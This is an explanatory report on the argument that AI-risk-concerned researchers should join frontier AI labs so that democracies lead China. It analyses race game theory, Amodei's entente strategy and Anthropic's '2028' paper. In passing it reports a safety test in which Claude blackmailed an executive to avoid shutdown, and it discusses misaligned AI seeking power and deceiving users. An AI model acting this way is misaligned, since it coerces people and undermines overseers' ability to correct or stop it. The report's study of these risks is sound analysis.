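# The democratic-lead argument for joining frontier AI work, and what it requires if the rival is far behind

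## Background: the researchers, the companies and the rival

The democratic-lead argument holds that people who worry about the risks of advanced AI should help a democracy, or a careful company within one, develop powerful AI before a worse actor does. It is aimed mostly at researchers and engineers who already think the technology could end in catastrophe. The advice seems odd because it asks them to reduce a danger by working on the technology that causes it. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) asked why AI-risk experts would ever call for a sprint to build the technology and then take part in it, given that they took the danger seriously when it was a fringe belief and worry about races more than most people do.

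The usual argument for joining frontier AI work is that somebody will build it anyway, and that it matters a great deal who does. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the first half of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that the basic development of AI seems inevitable and market forces drive it, whereas people can still do much to change the risks. The second half depends on how close the feared rival is. If the rival is close, a worried researcher may have good reason to help the less bad side. If the rival turns out to be far behind, or never tried, that reason is weaker, and a researcher who took a job because of it has to decide whether to stay, leave or press the employer to slow down.

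In this report, a recruit is a researcher or engineer concerned about AI risk who joins frontier AI work, or considers an invitation to join, partly because of the democratic-lead argument. The rival is the feared actor, usually China's government and the developers under its jurisdiction, but sometimes another company.

The people who fear AI are often the same people who want to be ahead in it. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI, "The Adolescence of Technology". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he warned of civilisation-level damage unless governments and companies act fast, and described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. He ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. In a statement a year earlier, after the AI summit in Paris, Anthropic said that democratic societies must lead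 in AI and cited its own evidence that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals. In June 2026, as Scientific American reported, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development.

### Powerful AI and the two fears

Powerful AI matches or exceeds expert humans across most intellectual work. Amodei defines it more strictly, as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Many writers prefer the term AGI, for artificial general intelligence. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reserve that term for systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. AI could reach such a level in most fields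 years before it does in every domain, so a forecast for one need not hold for the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm. Two of the risks they list matter most here. One is takeover by a misaligned system, in which an AI whose goals conflict with human values learns to gather power and resources, because those help with almost any goal, and people lose control of it. The other is misuse, in which owners use a system that obeys them to try to dominate everyone else. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all others.

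Most recruits fear both an AI takeover and a dictator with obedient AI. The first fear gives them a reason to slow down every developer, including their own employer, but the second gives them a reason to want someone else to build such AI before a dictator does.

### What frontier AI work involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of chips, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. They then train it further to be useful and behave acceptably, test it, and sell access to it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run,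 interpret the results and choose what to try next.

Anthropic says most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from sudden insight. In one of its examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days.

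Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their users or designers intend, and to find ways of checking that they do. Safety research includes alignment, but also covers monitoring models in use, making them harder to misuse or steal, and testing them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. This broader work is needed because an owner with bad intentions could still do harm with a perfectly aligned model. Some researchers stage situations in which a model might misbehave. In one such test, which Anthropic disclosed and Axios recounted, Claude blackmailed an executive over a supposed affair to avoid being shut down.

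Another line of work asks whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It matters because people may soon have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on the problem in which teams of Claude agents did the research. The floor was the score the weak supervisor achieved by itself, and the ceiling was the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. The measure of success was the share of the distance between them that a method recovered:

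(score achieved − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies sell.

### Why safety researchers work inside the companies

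That experiment also helps explain why so much safety research happens inside the firms that build the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present the reasons fairly. Researchers need powerful systems to study because it is often hard to tell whether a finding about a weak model will hold for a strong one. Powerful systems can also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned its alignment work around building an automated researcher of roughly human ability, and Google DeepMind also expects future AI to help people oversee other AI.

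Another, simpler reason is that the company owns the model and decides who sees it. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, while its own staff could already use it. Outsiders do contribute, but they can examine a model only as far as its owner allows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

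Researchers who join an AI company may not get the resources their work needs. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured. The team worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Journalists later reported that OpenAI had broken the promise, and the company disbanded the team in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team (Kannegieter, 2024), soon became a leading advocate of an American victory in the AI race.

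A recruit may also find it hard to separate safety work from a company's other work. The skills of the agents that ran Anthropic's supervision experiment would be just as useful for making the next model more capable.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are some months behind, though the gap varies. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September after American companies released newer models. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.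 AI also does a growing share of AI research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's September estimate, which was up from under 1% in February. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May. By November the figure had reached 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). A recruit who joins such a company today will spend much of the day directing and reviewing AI's work.

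### Compute, export controls and distillation

Compute is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. For more than a decade, models have become more capable as developers have used more compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, ranks compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI.

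The United States and its allies use export controls to restrict the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. For years, US law covered the sale of chips but let Chinese companies use them remotely in data centres abroad. A new US rule narrowed this gap in November 2026.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Anthropic and other American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, which would let those developers come close to the frontier with far less compute and money.

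### Leads and races

A lead is the number of months the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A lead in chips, or in how widely businesses and governments use AI, is different and can be much larger or smaller. In May 2026, Anthropic said that democracies had a substantial lead in compute, but that China's models trailed America's by a far narrower margin.

A rival is far behind if the leader could slow down long enough to do the safety work it says is needed without being overtaken. Whether a lead is long enough therefore depends on how long that work takes. A nine-month lead would be plenty if the work took three months, but far too short if it took two years.

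Racing means choosing how fast to develop AI based on the aim of being first. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a racing country therefore avoids anything that would slow its own development and tries to slow its competitors'. A country could do the second without the first. For example, a government that restricted chip sales to China but still made its own companies wait for safety tests would not be racing by this definition.

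The word "race" is itself disputed. Anthropic objects that it suggests a finish line, whereas the company expects a continuing contest for advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race needs a finish line, and say that people who want to race see that line as a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who doubts that AI will give anyone such an advantage can still care about staying ahead, but has less reason to fear coming second, because the losers could catch up later.

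### The argument in public

The argument's public career is short.

- 2022: Belfield warned that AI-risk experts might one day join a sprint against an opponent who was not racing, as American nuclear scientists and missile analysts had done before them.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, declared that the free world's survival would be at stake in the race to AGI.
- October 2024: Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI.
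- July 2025: The Trump administration released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which, as Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, reported, treats American dominance in AI as a foundation of national security.
- May 2026: Anthropic urged the US government in *2028* to secure a longer lead over China while it still could.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the idea, wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it was gaining ground among people in national security, AI safety and technology. He said some of them privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

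The democratic-lead argument comes in three versions. In the coalition version, which Amodei calls the entente strategy, a group of democracies secures the lead in powerful AI and uses it to contain adversaries and draw other states in. In the government version, the United States government directs a national programme to build powerful AI. People often compare this programme to the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner expected it in some form by 2027 or 2028. In the company version, which Tegmark attributes to a camp within the AI safety community, superintelligence is inevitable, so careful people should make sure their own company builds it first.

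A recruit can hold more than one of these at once. Someone who joins Anthropic to help the democracies is also, in practice, helping one company get ahead of the others.

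## The argument, premise by premise

Amodei, Aschenbrenner and the company camp that Tegmark described disagree about who should build powerful AI first. What they would tell a recruit is much the same, though, and it comes to seven steps:

1. Powerful AI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A rival is racing to build it and could win.
4. The rival's victory would be much worse than ours.
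5. Being ahead lets our side build powerful AI more safely.
6. This recruit's work would help our side get ahead or stay there.
7. So the recruit should join.

"Ours" means the coalition's, the American government's or the company's, depending on the version of the argument. The conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises, because joining might do more harm than good in some way they leave out, or the recruit might have something better to do. At most, the premises give a strong reason to join that other reasons could still outweigh.

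### What a recruit needs and a government does not

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon; an actor that controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage; a country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is already racing or probably will.

These assumptions are about national self-interest. On this view, a country should race if racing is good for that country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish this from the claim that a country morally ought to race. If everyone's interests count equally, the moral claim is true only if that country's victory would be much better for the world. They argue against the self-interested view because it assumes less, and they think the same objections also defeat the moral claim.

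To accept the argument, most recruits have to believe the moral claim that the rival's victory would be worse for people in general. A government can leave that question open. But a Brazilian engineer in San Francisco has no special reason to care about American security, and an American who worries about human extinction presumably cares about more than America.

The argument assumes that a rival's victory would be worse than our own, but our own might turn out worse than it sounds. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this fear reasonable, but adds that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains that if a system can overpower foreign armies, the few people who control it also have a decisive advantage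 over their fellow citizens.

A recruit also needs the premise about safety. Someone who thinks the technology could kill everyone can't justify racing without a promise to be careful, since it hardly matters which side built a system that nobody controls. A government can do without that promise if it considers AI takeover far-fetched.

Finally, the argument requires that the recruit's own work help maintain the lead. Unlike a government, which decides whether a whole national effort happens, a recruit adds one person to an effort that already exists, and if they say no, the company may hire the next candidate.

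### Why racing can pay even when the rival does not race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how supporters of racing see the situation. Two sides each choose whether to race. The numbers below are our side's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We do not race | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 2 |

If the rival races, we get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival holds back, we get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. We should therefore race in either case. The rival faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both sides race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

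This is awkward for the democratic-lead argument, because recruits usually hear that they must help since China is racing. With these payoffs, whether China races doesn't affect the decision. If China stopped and everyone believed it, racing would still be the better choice, with a higher payoff than before.

This result depends on the judgement that racing alone (4) is better than nobody racing (3). Someone who wants their country to dominate the world might well agree. It is harder to see why someone who fears AI takeover would, because their own side would be rushing to build the dangerous technology when nobody was forcing it to.

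Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not accept these payoffs, and they revise them in three steps.

| Outcome for our side | Supporters' view | After counting more risks | After doubting the advantage | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only we race | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They lower the value of a two-sided race because it makes several catastrophes more likely. Besides AI takeover and misuse, they count three others: a war to stop an opponent from getting AGI, a series of AI disruptions that wears society down until it collapses, and a gradual handover in which competing people and companies leave more and more to AI. They say solving alignment would remove only the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, although aligned systems might help with the rest. They also lower the value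 of racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation could reduce all these risks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy once they have cast doubt on the advantage. That is strictly true, but a government could disregard it because a country still loses nothing by racing. Racing now ties with holding back if the rival holds back, and still does better if the rival races. The case against racing therefore rests mostly on the last revision, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They make that revision without estimating how likely the necessary cooperation is.

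If we accept it, holding back becomes our better choice when the rival holds back (5 against 3), though racing is still better when the rival races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt: both sides prefer mutual restraint, but neither wants to hold back alone. Katzke and Futerman reach the same ordering with a wider gap between the top two outcomes: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a two-sided race and 0 for restraint against a racing rival.

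### When the rival's choice matters

Whether we should race depends on how racing alone compares with mutual restraint, and how a two-sided race compares with letting the rival race alone. If racing is better in both cases, we should race whatever the rival does. If it is worse in both, we should never race. If it is better only when the rival holds back, then a racing rival is a reason to stay out, though recruits hear that it is a reason to join.

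That leaves the trust dilemma, the only ordering of preferences in which we should race because the rival is racing and stop if the rival stops. So a recruit who says "I'm only here because of China" has to prefer mutual restraint to an unopposed victory for their own side.

The trust dilemma may not fit some recruits either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than an adversary's decisive advantage, but they set the point aside. If extinction is that much worse, a two-sided race could be worse than letting a rival race alone and win, provided that our joining makes extinction more likely. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. They consider his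 position extreme and do not rely on it, but a recruit who shares it has little reason to accept the democratic-lead argument.

### How much risk and how bad a rival

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, supposes a 50% chance of extinction if our side alone builds superintelligence and a 60% chance if the competitor builds it first. If neither side rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the one we would want and the one they would want. If the competitor is going to rush, we have a strong reason to rush too, because extinction is less likely if we come first, and the outcome is better if humanity survives. If the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk.

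Would that ever be worth it? It depends on how bad the rival's world order would be. Carlsmith does not put a number on this, but we can. Let a world led by our side be worth 100 and extinction 0, and let the compromise world be worth the average of ours and theirs. If the rival's world is worth 40, the compromise is worth 70, and the two options come out as follows:

- Mutual restraint: 0.9 × 70 = 63
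- Racing alone: 0.5 × 100 = 50

Restraint is clearly the better option. But if the rival's world is worth nothing, the compromise is worth only 50 and restraint is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, so racing is better. The two options are equal when the rival's world is worth about 11. On Carlsmith's percentages, racing against a rival who holds back makes sense only for someone who thinks life under that rival would be nearly as bad as extinction.

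*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, treats the question more generally. In its model, the country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. Two countries that go at the same speed have an even chance of coming first. If only one hurries, the cautious one comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country hurries, both lose c, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

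Suppose the other country is being cautious. Hurrying raises our chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and it brings on the cost. So hurrying pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, if x is 0.25 and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, a country gains 20 on average by hurrying, and will hurry unless the shared loss is more than 20. If the loss is less than 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, mutual caution is also stable, and the difficulty is getting both countries to choose it.

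If the other country is already hurrying, the model always favours hurrying too, because the loss c is fixed. One reckless country causes all of it, and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations. It is the most important one for a recruit, because it assumes that our own haste is harmless once the rival is hurrying. Carlsmith considers the opposite case, in which our attempt to align AI might fail in a different way from theirs, so our rushing adds to the risk of extinction that theirs creates. If that extra risk is large enough and coming first gains us little, the only rational outcome is for both sides to go slowly.

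The model also starts both countries level, so it cannot tell us what to do about a rival that is far behind.

### Does coming first bring a decisive advantage?

Supporters of racing seem to think that AI will at some level of ability let its owner dominate everyone who is one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a one-level lead will ever be enough. Perhaps an AI at level 30 would overwhelm a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the winner can dominate its rivals only if its lead is large.

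They give several reasons why that would be hard. More computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than advancing the frontier, especially for a follower who can use distillation. A rival could also steal the model. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A desperate rival could sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. Military strength may also depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which even a brilliant AI could not manufacture quickly.

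Katzke and Futerman say a decisive military advantage would require a sudden jump in military ability, since otherwise other states could keep pace or intervene. The jump would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at that enemy's mercy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says Aschenbrenner optimistically assumes that America could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses.

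The best reply is that AI may soon speed up AI research. If research went ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed, and a small lead could become huge before anyone caught up. This reply is stronger now than it was in 2025, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote, because AI does a growing share of AI research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, and that very fast progress makes losing control more likely. Katzke and Futerman agree. A general who thinks AI takeover is science fiction can ignore this answer, but a recruit cannot. Faster progress makes a decisive advantage more plausible, but it also leaves less time to make the AI safe.

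AI may also help companies improve their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of their objections is conclusive, and they lower the value of racing alone only modestly. That seems about right. They have shown that a decisive advantage is far from guaranteed, but even a modest chance of a dictatorship dominating the world would be worth a good deal of effort to prevent.

### Is the rival bound to race?

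Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, replying that nobody is in that position. In 2025, they noted, governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many frontier models for anyone to download. They thought none of this looked like a race for AGI. They also cite the researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in public rhetoric or investment for the view that China was racing to build AGI.

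They add that racing can create the rival America fears, because China may conclude that it must race too, or that mutual restraint is hopeless.

The fact that people are racing does not show that racing is wise. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The cities' hurry does not show that they gain by having a horse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find in a model of competing firms that once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A recruit who fears a rival company should therefore not take that company's speed as evidence that speed is a good idea.

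In Perry World House's 2025 collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another. On that view, getting through the period faster could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that fast development is already making developers cut corners, and could end in accidents, misuse or war.

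The most serious reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that some actors do not believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that an actor who thinks alignment risks are imaginary may rush regardless of what others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. If others show restraint, such an actor will not reciprocate.

Trust is a problem even between countries that believe in the danger. In every game Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that expects its rival to hurry will want to hurry too, so restraint depends on each side being able to check on the other. Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, each with a chance that AGI arrives. If hurrying would leave a country better off in a single round, keeping both sides cautious gets harder as AGI gets closer.

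Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about verification. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres and would look different from ordinary commercial AI, so inspectors could monitor it without seeing many other secrets. Carlsmith thinks that limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years, but that research into better algorithms is much harder to monitor. He calculates that, at recent rates of improvement, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader made no further progress. He worries that restraint could give authoritarian states an advantage, and complains that people in AI safety are often unwilling to admit this.

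Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. They are unsure about it because a mistaken attack on a data centre could escalate into nuclear war.

It is not inevitable that a rival will race, and governments can make it more or less likely. A recruit has far less influence. Beijing will not change its plans because one more engineer joined Anthropic. A recruit can therefore treat what the rival is doing almost entirely as a question of fact.

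### Three reasons to join

People who make the democratic-lead argument often run together three different reasons for joining.

One reason to join frontier AI work is to stop the rival from winning. This reason holds only if the rival is trying to win, could win, and its victory would be much worse than ours.

Another reason is to gain time for safety. A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down on its own and do more safety work without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can do this only for as long as its lead lasts. This reason would apply just as well if the closest competitor were a well-meaning but hasty company in Toronto.

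The last reason, which does not involve China, is to have influence from inside. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was leaving a charitable funder to help design Claude's character. He wrote that a frontier company is unusually well placed to study dangerous behaviour in advanced models, publish safety research, set good examples for the industry and support sensible regulation. He was wary of counting on Anthropic to do these things when they would badly hurt its business.

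| Reason for joining | Does it mention a rival? | Must the rival be worse than us? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the rival | Yes | Yes |
| Gain time for safety | Yes, any competitor close enough to force the pace | No |
| Have influence from inside | No | No |

Carlsmith's argument does involve a rival when he turns from his own job to his employer's business. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and does not think that medical or economic benefits currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it otherwise.

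Carlsmith judges Anthropic's conduct separately from his own. He says that, to a first approximation, a person who joins an organisation strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. If he turned out to be wrong, that alone would not settle for him whether he should work there. He knows people doing valuable safety work at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful.

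## A coalition of democracies that stays ahead

Amodei's entente strategy is for democracies to get far enough ahead of China to deter it, then use part of the time gained to build powerful AI more carefully. It offers something both to recruits who want to stop the rival and to those who want more time for safety. Amodei has developed the strategy in essays and interviews since October 2024. Anthropic adopted much of it in its *2028* paper of May 2026, but wrote far less there about building AI carefully.

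### How the strategy would work

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is hopeful about medicine and poverty but much less so about politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and worries that better propaganda and surveillance will help dictators. He therefore wants democracies to be strong enough to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Otherwise, authoritarian states might overpower them, and nobody could stop those states from abusing their own citizens.

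The strategy begins with the coalition securing its own supply of chips, building larger models quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls these the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. He says China is several years behind the United States in making the best chips in large numbers, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within that time. He does not expect the restrictions to work for longer than that, because China will eventually build its own chips. The strategy therefore depends heavily on powerful AI arriving soon. If it took fifteen years, the restrictions could stop working before the coalition needed its lead.

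The coalition then uses AI to become militarily superior, which Amodei calls the stick. He thinks a country needs comparable AI to defend itself against powerful AI, because otherwise it could not match the enemy's drones or hackers. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He worries that even nuclear weapons might not save it, because powerful AI could find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. If he is right, Beijing has good reason to fear a coalition with much better AI, and to act before the coalition gets that far.

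The incentive for other countries is a share in the benefits, an offer Amodei compares to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered them civilian nuclear technology. By June 2026 he had a much fuller list of benefits for members. They would trade chips and chipmaking machines freely, help to defend one another, share intelligence, and coordinate approval of new medicines so that AI-designed drugs reached patients sooner. In return, Amodei wants them to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. They would also coordinate their rules on biological risks, cyber risks and autonomy risks (AI acting against people's wishes).

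Democracies that already agree with one another would join the coalition first, followed by less natural partners willing to meet the standards. Each would keep authority over its own affairs. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, but thinks even a partial coalition could contain the regimes that stayed outside. In his 2024 essay, he hoped democracies would keep the upper hand for good, which he called an "eternal 1991" after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

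The Chinese Communist Party has less obvious reasons to take this deal than a middle-sized country does. To join, it would have to give up the AI surveillance that helps it stay in power, and Amodei entertains the view that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. The party might therefore see the invitation as a request to step down. The strategy can still work if staying outside becomes bad enough, but then it relies much more on pressure than on the benefits of joining.

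Critics also dislike dividing the world into two camps. A writer in Current Affairs, an American political magazine, calls Amodei's view of international relations shockingly simplistic and says it pits good democracies against bad autocracies. That is somewhat unfair to Amodei, who ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of actors that might misuse AI to seize power, just below the Chinese Communist Party.

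### A lead that democracies can spend

Amodei connected the lead to safety in February 2025, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. His 2024 passage on the entente doesn't discuss making AI safe. If the United States and China were neck and neck, he said, both would rationally keep pushing ahead, and American opponents of safety laws would be right that China would overtake America if it slowed down. But if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

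He described two ways to get such a lead. A country can speed up, but the faster it goes, the less time it has to be careful. It can also hold its adversary back, which doesn't reduce that time. This is why he cares so much about export controls. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

In April 2025 Amodei said he would most like to use the time for progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. He hoped researchers would learn to examine a model for signs of deception or power-seeking, much as a doctor examines a patient with an MRI scan. He thought export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that this lead could determine whether the method worked before powerful AI arrived.

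His own forecasts make that a gamble. He strongly expected a mature version of the method within five to ten years, but thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's more modest goal for 2027 was to reliably detect most problems in a model. A year or two might be enough to reach that goal, but not to cover a gap of five years.

*The Adolescence of Technology* makes the idea part of a general plan. Amodei considers it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He says that if one company refuses to build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. But he argues that democracies could delay those countries by a few years by denying them chips. The democracies could use that time to build powerful AI with more attention to its risks, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably.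 He describes the result as a slight moderation in the pace of development.

One company cannot do this alone, because if it slows down it may lose to an American competitor long before China catches up. Amodei therefore wants one legal framework for every company in the democracies. As he told ChinaTalk, the law can bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, while nothing comparable binds the American and Chinese governments. But he was quite sceptical, in a footnote to his April 2025 essay, that even companies within democracies could slow down to deal with risk. He compared it to stopping a freight train with your toe, and thought it would become just barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged.

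The buffer therefore requires governments to hold China back and to restrain their own companies. In January 2026 Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and regulation.

### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic wrote *2028* to persuade those policymakers. It describes two hypothetical worlds in 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to have arrived.

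In the good scenario, Washington has tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking machines and acted to disrupt distillation. Well-funded enforcement makes it increasingly hard for China to smuggle restricted chips or use them remotely in data centres abroad. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Every company at the frontier is American. Powerful AI is already used in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and the life sciences. Most of the world uses American AI, which brings America more allies and talented researchers, who help it stay ahead.

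In the bad scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster than America does, including in its armed forces, and its hackers get further into other countries' critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell poorer countries cheap data centres that run second-rate but good enough models.

In its introduction, Anthropic warns that China could overtake America, but in its bad scenario America still has slightly better models. The gap between the models in that scenario is close to today's. Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more in May, and Ahmed reported in late November that it might be as much as nine months. On this view, having the best model is not enough, and a recruit who thinks the job is done at that point wants much less than Anthropic does.

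Anthropic gives two reasons why a large American lead would make AI safer. One is that close competition makes companies rush their releases and makes governments afraid to regulate. The other is that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead, because it then has more influence over how China and others behave.

The claim about talks is the less convincing of the two. Anthropic supports it mainly by arguing that a much stronger America would have more leverage, because it could offer Beijing more and demand more. That could be true of trade, but if China is far behind, it may hear any proposal to slow down as a proposal to stay behind, and the United States may see little need to restrain itself in return. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei was relatively sceptical of cooperation with China and guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer.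 He said that really compelling evidence that AI threatened every country could change this, but a larger American lead would not provide that evidence.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that stricter chip controls will undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, especially if governments one day use features built into chips to verify an agreement. He concedes that the controls might still be worthwhile, but says Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback.

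### Can a lead keep growing while someone spends it?

Anthropic's head of national security also described the company's aims to a Senate subcommittee, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). The recommendations were meant to secure "as large of a lead as possible" for the United States and its allies, and to keep China behind for as long as possible. Chhabra also wanted voluntary international standards that would encourage developers to test models before release, but did not propose using any of the lead to slow down.

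| Date | Source | Size of the lead | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Amodei, speaking to ChinaTalk | Two years, as an example | Perhaps spend six months on safety |
| April 2025 | Amodei, on interpretability | One or two years | Spend a portion on learning to inspect models |
| December 2025 | Chhabra | As large as possible | Maintain American leadership |
| January 2026 | Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* | A few years at most | Spend it on building powerful AI more carefully |
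| May 2026 | Anthropic, in *2028* | 12 to 24 months and growing | Set rules, deter aggression, bargain with Beijing |

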